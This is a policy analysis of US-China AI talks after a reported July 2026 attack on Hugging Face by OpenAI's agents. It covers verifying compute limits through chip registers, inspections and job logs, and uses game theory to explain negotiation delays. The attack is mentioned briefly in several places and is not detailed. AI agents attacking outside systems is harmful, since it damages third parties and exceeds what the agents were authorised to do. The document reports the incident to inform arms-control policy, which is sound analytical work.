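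The incident channel could be useful if AI agents from one country broke into the other's power grid or hospitals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. But the September texts do not define an incident. On 17 November, almost eight weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By comparison, the Cold War hotline entered service ten weeks after the agreement to create it was signed.

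### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent said on 10 November that the coming dialogue would cover methods of testing advanced models and a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their whole meeting lasted about an hour.

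It is less clear whether their officials held the separate dialogue. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November. By early December neither government appears to have announced that the round took place, who attended or what it produced. The lack of an announcement after a few days is weak evidence that the round didn't happen, since China's commerce ministry had taken six days to announce an online meeting of the two countries' new trade board on 13 November.

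The main reported result of the leaders' own meeting is the understanding on military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements include it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, which also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

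The Bletchley Declaration and the Lima statement are voluntary joint commitments, the second of the four levels. The Shenzhen understanding barely reaches that level, because only the American side has described it. The dialogue and the incident channel are promises to communicate, and a country could keep both without slowing its AI development.

### The four dates

| Step | Trigger | Talks open | Agreement | First working checks | Months from trigger to agreement |
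|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | June 2023: Britain announces a summit | Before the summit | November 2023 | None | 5 |
| Nuclear statement | November 2023: Biden and Xi agree to talk | May 2024 | November 2024 | None | 12 |
| Dialogue and incident channel | July 2026: attack on Hugging Face | September 2026 | September 2026 | None | 2 |
| Limits on frontier AI | November 2023: Bletchley Declaration | None | None | None | None |

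The two governments announced the incident channel 71 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, and the American companies signed their White House Accord after 75 days. The attack may not have been the cause, because Trump and Xi had already met in May and needed results for a state visit. The channel took 34 months if the count starts with Biden and Xi's November 2023 agreement to talk.

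Trump and Xi have another opportunity on 14 and 15 December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 (Sky News Arabia, *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, 2026), so trade will take up some of the time they could spend on AI.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Trump later allowed some sales. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the best chip China could buy with a licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China wanted to build its own chips, though he thought the country was "probably many years behind".

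On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new limits cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. China's commerce ministry said on 1 December that American rules on remote computing were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*. The ministry also complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned a Chinese AI start-up over an accusation of stealing trade secrets, which the ministry called baseless.

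The chip controls help the United States stay ahead, which gives it more room to slow down without being overtaken. They also give Chinese leaders reason to suspect that a joint slowdown would be another way to hold China back. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but the September texts do not link chips to safety.

### How far ahead the United States is

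Estimates of the American lead run from months to years, partly because they measure different things. Bessent was talking about chips. Epoch AI, a research group, compared models and estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is close to Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months.

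Epoch combines scores from many tests into one index and asks how long ago an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese one. If the gap is G points and the American frontier is rising by s points a year, then

lead in months ≈ 12 × G/s.

A 10-point gap equals eight months of progress when the frontier rises by 15 points a year, but only four months when it rises by 30. If AI speeds up its own development, the American lead, measured in months, could shrink even if the gap in ability stays the same.

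Published scores can also understate the gap between American and Chinese models. An American company may keep its best model for internal use, and a Chinese developer may train its model to do well on popular tests. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found them behind American models on almost every test, and furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity.

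Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks. That confidence may also make him less willing to accept a limit, just as the atomic monopoly made American officials less willing in 1946. If China thinks as the Soviet Union and Brazil did, it will want to close the gap before it agrees to a freeze.

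### Chinese open-weight models

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or change the model. A developer cannot recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Bessent cites these models as a reason not to slow down. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But he has identified a real difficulty for an agreement. If two countries limit training but let developers publish weights, a third country can build on whatever they release. A ban on publishing weights would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because many Chinese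 companies win users abroad by giving models away.

### Trump's refusal and China's proposals

Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". At the summit, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He seems willing to accept safety rules that cost American companies little, but a joint slowdown would cost them a lot. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

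Xi used the same summit to ask for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In July 2025 his premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The United States is unlikely to join a body that its main rival designed and hosts. China also has little to lose by asking for restraint, because it is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down. If the United States offered to accept the same limits as China, Xi's response would show whether he was sincere.

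Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to follow content rules. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public, so a company could secretly train a more powerful model without breaking them. China therefore has officials who are used to examining AI companies, but no existing limit on training that it could offer in exchange for a US limit.

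### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AGI before anyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that such a race would defeat itself. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and draw three consequences:

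- A country that is about to lose everything has a reason to attack or sabotage the leader first, which could start a war between nuclear powers.
- A country in a hurry spends less time making sure that it can control what it builds.
- If the project succeeds, the few people who run it hold overwhelming power over their own country too, which endangers American democracy even if the United States wins.

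They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

The payoffs from the first section show how much depends on the size of the danger. Suppose that any race, even by one country alone, ends in disaster with probability r, and that disaster is worth 0 to both. A country that races alone now gets 5(1 − r) on average, while a kept deal is worth 3. Racing alone is the worse choice only if r is above 40%. If p is the chance that the other country keeps the deal, keeping it is at least as good as racing when

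3p ≥ (1 − r)(4p + 1).

If the danger, r, is 50%, a country should keep the deal when it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to keep it too. If r is 70%, a one-in-six chance is enough. If r is below 40%, restraint is not the better choice in a single round, however much the country trusts the other. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive and puts the danger at 10% can therefore consistently favour a race.

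The value of being first strengthens that reply. If racing alone would bring 20 instead of 5, r would have to exceed 85%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable American lead is also the best route to safety, because a country that is well ahead can slow down at the most dangerous stage and still stay ahead. But if the lead is only seven months, the United States could delay only briefly, and China might use that time to catch up or to sabotage the American project.

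Doubts about verification weaken the case for cooperation even if the danger is high. A government that cannot see inside its rival's programme has to guess how likely it is that its rival has stopped, and a wrong guess could leave it facing a decisively stronger opponent. Neither country has offered the other access to its data centres.

Past conduct gives each side reasons to distrust the other. American officials accuse Chinese companies of stealing trade secrets, and the United States tightened chip controls three days before a friendly summit with China. These grievances would matter less if both governments believed the danger was extreme, because they would then need less trust to prefer a deal. Trump, however, describes the technology as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". If he believes that, he has no reason to accept Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, even if he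 trusts Xi.

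## How compliance with AI limits could be checked, and how soon

Inspectors could start counting the AI chips in American and Chinese data centres within months of an agreement. They probably couldn't check what the chips are computing until years later, because the equipment for that is still at the pilot stage. A complete halt would be easier to check than the slowdown Amodei proposes, because inspectors can see that a data centre is off but can't tell by looking whether a running one is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

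Rivals may refuse to sign an AI agreement if they cannot check whether the others are complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on verification. The SALT arms talks support this view, since the superpowers froze the number of their missile launchers only after satellites could count them.

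### What there is to check

A limit on training compute caps the amount of arithmetic that goes into a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as multiplying two numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds.

Chips are usually counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at half its top speed. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take one H100 about 32 years, 16 of them two years, and 100,000 of them less than three hours. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To enforce a limit on the size of such runs, inspectors need to know how many chips exist and what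 they have been used for, but not how dangerous the resulting model is.

A capability threshold, such as the one OpenAI proposed in November 2026, would require testing the model itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list three difficulties: confirming that the developer has supplied the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and having a test that works. The science of testing models is young, and a test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. The model also has to exist before anyone can test it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a compute limit partly because it can stop a training run before a dangerous ability appears.

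A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, is harder still to check. An inspector would have to know about every running copy of the model and distinguish safety research from work on future models, though the same people might do both with the same model on the same chips. Even people inside the company could disagree about which experiments count as safety research. A ban on any internal use would be easier to check, because inspectors would only need to establish which model was running.

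### Company reports and whistleblowers

Companies could begin by reporting how they use their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job, with its chip-hours, user, model and data, and publish the totals. In their example, pacing cuts the share of computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

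This kind of log needs a database rather than new chips, but a company could mislabel or omit jobs. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic version would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but they think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

Whistleblowers can reveal violations that are missing from logs. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so a large secret project would probably involve someone with doubts.

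The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. These protections would help someone who could leave the country, but an engineer at a guarded military site might have no safe way to report anything.

### Outside auditors

Auditors can compare a company's claims with its internal records. Embedded evaluators already do some of this at Anthropic and OpenAI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes compulsory audits above a compute threshold, covering the model and the developer's information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

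An auditor can miss an undisclosed project, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to admit the other's auditors. If they agreed, auditors could test a rival's model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this testing to be possible soon but doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government.

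### Chip registers and power monitoring

Inspectors would use a register of chip clusters to know where to look. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

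Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch AI's count of about 20 million AI chips, which Epoch expects to double roughly every nine months. At that rate, the world would add about seven million chips in the 120 days allowed for the register, so inspectors would have to count new chips at the factory as well as find existing ones. Counting at the factory is practical because few companies can make the chips. Scher and colleagues say that TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them.

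Electricity use can reveal large sites missing from the register. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can see the power lines and substations. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips.

Power readings show how big and how busy a data centre is, but they are poor evidence of what it is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the readings with the power that a company's declared work should have used. Engineers still have to develop suitable sensors and work out how much power each kind of job needs.

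### On-site inspection

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras as soon as governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately. Visits could confirm that a register of chips was accurate, or that chips were off, but inspectors would need other tools to learn what running chips were being used for.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David, 2026), whose author disclaims expertise, says a halt signed now would therefore probably mean closing data centres. Better verification tools would let them reopen for permitted work.

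Restricting the connections between chips may be a quicker way to let some of them keep running. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering text questions does. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. This method would become less reliable if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

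The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year of suspected secret sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. But its Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and the council's initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch tried to avoid this problem in 1946 by removing the veto on punishment, but the Soviet Union refused. A fixed number of inspections that neither country could veto would be safer, if both accepted it.

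### Checks on recorded training runs

Inspectors could also check a company's log by repeating some of the work. The company would hand over the code, data and saved results for a sample of jobs, and inspectors would re-run them in a data centre that both sides trusted. If 1% of the entries are false and inspectors choose n at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

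or 63% for 100 entries and 95% for 300. The chance of recognising it is lower, because a cheat could design code and data to pass the test. Honest results may also differ slightly when a job runs again.

The log must account for nearly all the chips' time. A data centre running 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 300,000 chip-days. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 11,700 chip-days, or 3.9% of that. If 6% of the time were unaccounted for, the company could hide a prohibited run of this size every month. That error might still be acceptable for Dean and Larsen's purpose, which is to show that a company has moved much of its computing power away from capabilities research.

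Working equipment for checking compliance exists only in trials. Amodo, a British engineering company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips, using devices that copy the data passing between them. It also says another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

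Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that the AI verification field has about 15 full-time engineers and has spent less than £15 million on research for international agreements. He runs Amodo and is asking for government support, so he has an interest in emphasizing how small the field is, but Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, also describes a small group of engineers. Milton wants governments and companies to hold joint experiments in 2027. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most verification methods would need years of research.

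### Chips that report or limit their own use

A chip could be designed to keep a secure record of its own work, block its own use in a large cluster, or stop working unless several governments renewed its licence. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually give the clearest view of how chips are used. But many existing chips might need replacing, and each country would have to trust that the other's suppliers had not hidden a way around the controls. A government might also fear that a rival would use a remote off switch as a weapon.

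Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, expect it to take two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a competent government, though less secure versions might take months. They think engineers could then fit the controls to existing chips in one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one device, a secure processor attached to each chip. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years. Neither estimate is based on a completed product.

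### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI researchers want to stop superintelligence development until it is safe, possibly for decades. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is below what some existing models used. The draft also forbids some research into better algorithms and chips.

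Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign this, so they describe six stages that could lead to it:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure communication channels, confidentially disclose their data centres and most consequential systems each year, and give notice of major training runs.
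3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They put the full agreement into effect, with other countries.
5. Researchers use the pause to work on safety and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world develops superintelligence under common safeguards.

The researchers call this path hypothetical and give no dates for its stages. By early December 2026, the two governments had announced an incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, but had not agreed to disclose data centres or give notice of training runs. The second stage would be useful even if the governments went no further, because each could compare the other's declarations with its own intelligence before either had to give anything up. Argentina and Brazil likewise told each other about their enrichment plants years before they agreed to inspections.

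In the fourth stage, governments would start with the largest clusters, monitoring those above 10,000 H100s from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, with 16 to 100 H100s, would take until the second year. That is after the draft's 120-day deadline for the register, so the first version of the register would probably be incomplete.

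### From signature to first inspection

Suppose the United States and China sign a compute limit without having prepared to enforce it. They ratify it while officials work out the detailed inspection rules, which the MIRI draft leaves to annexes.

| Step | Starts | Time needed | Months after signature when complete | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | At signature | 4 months | 4 | Assumption, based on SALT I |
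| Inspection rules | At signature | 6 months | 6 | Assumption |
| Chip register | At entry into force | 120 days | 8 | MIRI draft |
| Recruiting and training inspectors | When the rules are ready | 3 months | 9 | Assumption, based on INPO |
| First inspection | When inspectors and register are ready | 1 day | 9 | Access time for challenge inspections in the MIRI draft |

The total is about nine months. It could be about six if inspectors were trained and rules agreed before signature. The agreement would then take two months to enter into force, as the 1963 test ban did, and the register would take four. The total could also be much longer. Ratification of the Washington Naval Treaty took 18 months, and the first inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 23 months after the treaty itself. With those durations and three months to train inspectors, the total would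 be 44 months.

The first inspection would confirm only the number and location of the chips. If engineers began work on secure chip controls when the agreement was signed, Scher and colleagues' figures imply that existing chips would have them three to seven years later. Until then, the MIRI draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Governments would probably resist closing services that millions of people use, and might accept resident inspectors and restricted connections instead. Occasional visits would not be enough, because a large data centre could finish a prohibited run in a few hours.

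### Better algorithms

A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as developers learn to use computing power more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much after t years as one of 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ does today. A 16-chip cluster, which is too small to require registration, now needs two years to reach the banned level. After two years of progress at this rate, it could achieve the same capability in 81 days.

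Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit whenever models reached the same test scores with less computing power. This would keep the limit up to date, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. To address this, MIRI proposes restricting research into such efficiency gains and enforcing the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where researchers work. MIRI's researchers admit that a few people working with ordinary computers could be hard to detect.

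AI models make a research ban harder to enforce because they can do some of the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much towards superintelligence. In November 2026, METR found that help from AI had nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic. A compute limit signed now would therefore also need checks on how developers use their existing models, which are the hardest part of verifying a waiting period. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government prepare by defining when automated AI research becomes dangerous and by funding verification technology.

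### Hidden sites

A government might sign an agreement and keep a secret data centre. Small sites are hard to find, and developers may be able to train one model across many of them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for data centres.

Factory records can't account for chips that are already missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, which also makes some of its own AI chips. Even 100,000 would be enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ many times over. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might find many of the missing chips, but the two countries would have to accept some uncertainty. They could accept more uncertainty under a higher limit, because breaking it would take more chips and more time.

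### Trade secrets

Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also learn how a rival builds its models. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this with the dispute over whether to allow three or seven nuclear inspections a year. Measures that protect secrets leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand further inspections.

Engineers hope to verify compliance without exposing secrets by checking only narrow claims. For example, a device might confirm that a data centre had run only an approved model, without revealing the model's weights or its customers' data. Neither side could rely on such a device until its own experts had examined it and tried to defeat it. The MIRI draft also forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data, and allows less physical access to sensitive sites.

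Governments can practise inspections before they have a treaty. Milton points out that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. He suggests holding similar trials in British data centres. The United States and China could each run such trials at home without showing the other anything.

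## How long negotiations take, and why rivals delay deals both want

Governments that succeed in negotiating an agreement usually take two or three years. Regional trade agreements have taken 28 months on average, and multilateral agreements on all kinds of subjects have averaged 2.9 years. In 2023, Oliver Guest of the research group Rethink Priorities forecast that the United States and China would take about four years to sign a treaty limiting AI training, once concern about extreme risks was high enough to make one possible.

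Negotiating an agreement would therefore probably take much longer than the nine months or so that inspectors might then need to start counting chips. These figures cover only talks that succeeded, and nearly half of the trade negotiations that the United States and Canada began between 1980 and 2020 produced no agreement.

### What makes talks longer

Political scientists had little data on the length of negotiations until Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, described 170 multilateral agreements. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, then used 168 agreements to test several possible causes of delay. She found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security lasted longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. An AI treaty might therefore move faster if Washington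 or Beijing proposed it than if the United Nations did. But governments may leave the hardest security disputes to international organisations, in which case the organisation would not be the cause of the delay.

More detailed results exist for trade. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they announced a deal. They then fitted a Cox model, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

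h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

Here h(t) is the rate at which talks that are still going after time t reach a deal, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate. Each x is a feature of the talks, and its β measures how much that feature speeds up or slows down the talks.

β for the logarithm of the number of countries is −0.642, so doubling the number of countries multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.642), or about 0.64. Including countries from more than one region roughly halves the rate. Richer countries and those that trade more finish sooner.

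World trade rounds show the same pattern, though less consistently. The first round, in 1947, took 23 countries six months, while the Uruguay Round took 123 countries more than seven years, from 1986 to 1994. But 38 countries needed only seven months in 1950-51, and a group of 26 needed 22 months a decade later, so the subject of the talks must matter too.

The United States and China have the advantage of being only two parties. Ye, who has collected newer data on trade bargaining, also finds that talks between two countries end sooner than larger ones. But almost everything in an AI treaty would be new to the United States and China, since neither has ever accepted a limit on AI training, and this is a disadvantage. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, examined 198 trade negotiations and found that democracies generally finished faster than autocracies, except when a deal required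 countries to go beyond their earlier agreements on about 19% or more of its provisions.

### The talks that fail

Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments signed. Konken's *Choosing not to conclude* (2021) covers every trade negotiation that the United States or Canada announced and began between 1980 and 2020. She counted talks as failed if the parties had not met for at least 18 months and had no stated plan to meet in the next 12. By that test, 46% failed. The 30 or so failed negotiations lasted at least 1,942 months in total, or about five years each.

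Changes of government were an important reason for failure, because a new leader had less interest in finishing what a predecessor had started. The American and Chinese talks on AI ended in the same way, with one round in May 2024 and no second round before Joe Biden left office. Konken also found that most of the failed talks were between a rich democracy and a poorer autocracy, and that success depended heavily on how close the two sides' preferences were.

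Even Konken's figures leave out proposals that never led to a first round of talks, and she says nobody can know how many there were. A study of formal talks would also miss most of the eleven years Argentina and Brazil spent reaching mutual inspections, because the formal talks took less than eight months.

Enforcement is another problem, particularly for AI. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect to be able to enforce. They may talk for show or sign something vague, but they won't spend years on the details. Serious negotiations therefore tend to be about things governments already know how to check. The two or three years in the datasets would be a fair guide for AI only once both countries believed they could detect cheating.

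### Why a longer future can delay a deal

In the game described earlier, two developers keep a deal because each expects to meet the other again. Fearon points out that they must first agree on a deal, and they will usually want different ones. The United States might want to freeze computing power at today's levels, while China might want equal limits and an end to chip controls. Each could prefer either deal to racing and still spend years waiting for the other to give way.

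Fearon models this as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose something for as long as they hold out, and the first to give in gets the worse deal. Suppose the two countries are in the same position. Let D be how much more a country gets each year from the better deal than from the worse one, and G how much more it gets each year from the worse deal than from no deal. Let r be the annual discount rate, which is high when a country cares little about the future or doubts that the deal will last.

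A country that holds out loses G a year. If its rival gives in first, it gains D a year from then on, which is worth D/r. Holding out is exactly as good as giving in when the rival gives in at a rate of rG/D a year. The same is true for the other side, so in Fearon's slowest equilibrium the two reach a deal at a combined rate of 2rG/D, and

average delay = D/(2rG) years.

In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 1 a year to a country, the worse deal 0 and no deal −5, so D is 1 and G is 5. At a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year, and the countries have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. At 5% the average is two years, and at 1% it is ten. More patient countries wait longer because they value the better deal more, which makes each year without a deal a smaller loss by comparison.

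Rivals who expect the race to last longer can keep a deal more easily, because the deal can hold even if cheating takes longer to detect. But they also take longer to reach one. With the payoffs in Fearon's example, if the monthly chance that the race will end falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the average delay in reaching a deal rises from about one month to ten. Rivals who think superintelligence is close should therefore settle quickly, but they would need very fast inspections to trust the deal.

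Delay can be longer still when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal. In a second version of the model, a deal is again worth 1 or 0 a year, and each country loses between 1 and 2 a year without one. Each knows only its own loss. At a discount rate of 10%, a country that loses 1.5 a year holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 holds out for 17. A country can claim that it hardly needs a deal, but it proves this by waiting. In 1921 Charles Evans Hughes learned from the intercepted Japanese telegrams how much Japan would concede, without a long wait.

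Fearon gives some historical evidence that governments reason this way. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He knew that the arms race was expensive but expected the other side to tire of it first. An American official who believes that chip controls will leave China further behind each year has the same reason to wait, and so does a Chinese official who expects to catch up.

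Deadlines only partly solve the problem of delay. Fearon found that the deadlines trade negotiators set for themselves were largely useless. But governments made the concessions that completed the Kennedy Round in 1967 just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, governments let even that kind of deadline pass.

An important weakness of the model, which Fearon acknowledges, is that it allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can usually offer something in between. If each side knew what the other would accept, they could compromise at once. If they didn't, either a quick agreement or a long standoff would be possible in theory. Talks also drag on because the subject is complicated or a leader has to win support at home. Holding out is therefore one of several causes of delay, but it is the one that can keep rivals from a deal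 even after they agree that racing is bad for both.

### Time limits and exit clauses

If a long future encourages countries to hold out, an agreement with an end date should be quicker to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested this on a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements with no time limit took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term.

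In Fearon's terms, a time limit shrinks the prize for holding out. An extra 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today at a discount rate of 10%. An extra 1 a year for T years is worth

(1 − e^(−0.1T))/0.1,

which is only about 1.8 for a two-year agreement. The effect is weaker if both sides expect to renew on the same terms, because the first agreement then sets the pattern for the later ones.

Governments don't choose time limits at random, so the limits may not explain the whole difference. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that governments use time limits more when the future is uncertain and when they are more risk-averse. They may also prefer short terms for simple tasks that would be quick to negotiate anyway. Six governments negotiated the coal and steel treaty in ten months even though it was to last fifty years, which makes it an exception to the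 general pattern.

A short first term would still suit an AI agreement. Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model will need in five years, and a government may accept a limit for two years that it would refuse for twenty. But the limit might lapse at the worst time. Japan's naval limits ended on the earliest date the Washington treaty allowed, just as its navy wanted to build more ships.

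An exit clause offers some of the same reassurance, because a country that can leave has less to fear from bad terms. Countries can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. Under the Paris climate agreement, they had to wait three years after it took effect before giving notice, and then another year before leaving. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves.

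The notice period for leaving an AI agreement would have to be longer than a country needs to gain a decisive lead. In Gan's example, a follower needs roughly nine to 12 months to catch a paused leader, so six months' notice would be too short if the other countries needed nine to 12 months to respond. Long notice also helps only if inspectors stay until it ends, since a country that has decided to leave has little reason to follow the rules.

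### Guest's forecast

Guest considered a treaty that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI that did not do what people wanted, verify compliance through inspections and records kept on chips, and stop exports of AI chips to countries outside the treaty. He measured time from what he calls a risk awareness moment, the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme countermeasures possible, though not inevitable.

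He began with five groups of past agreements and gave each a weight according to how relevant he thought it was.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean time (years) | Interval measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature |
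| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force of the inspection agreement |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

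The weighted average is

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years.

Guest lowered this to four years, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between two and eight. He expected fear of catastrophe to make leaders hurry. But they might wait to learn which safety measures worked, and a few months might pass between the risk awareness moment and the first talks.

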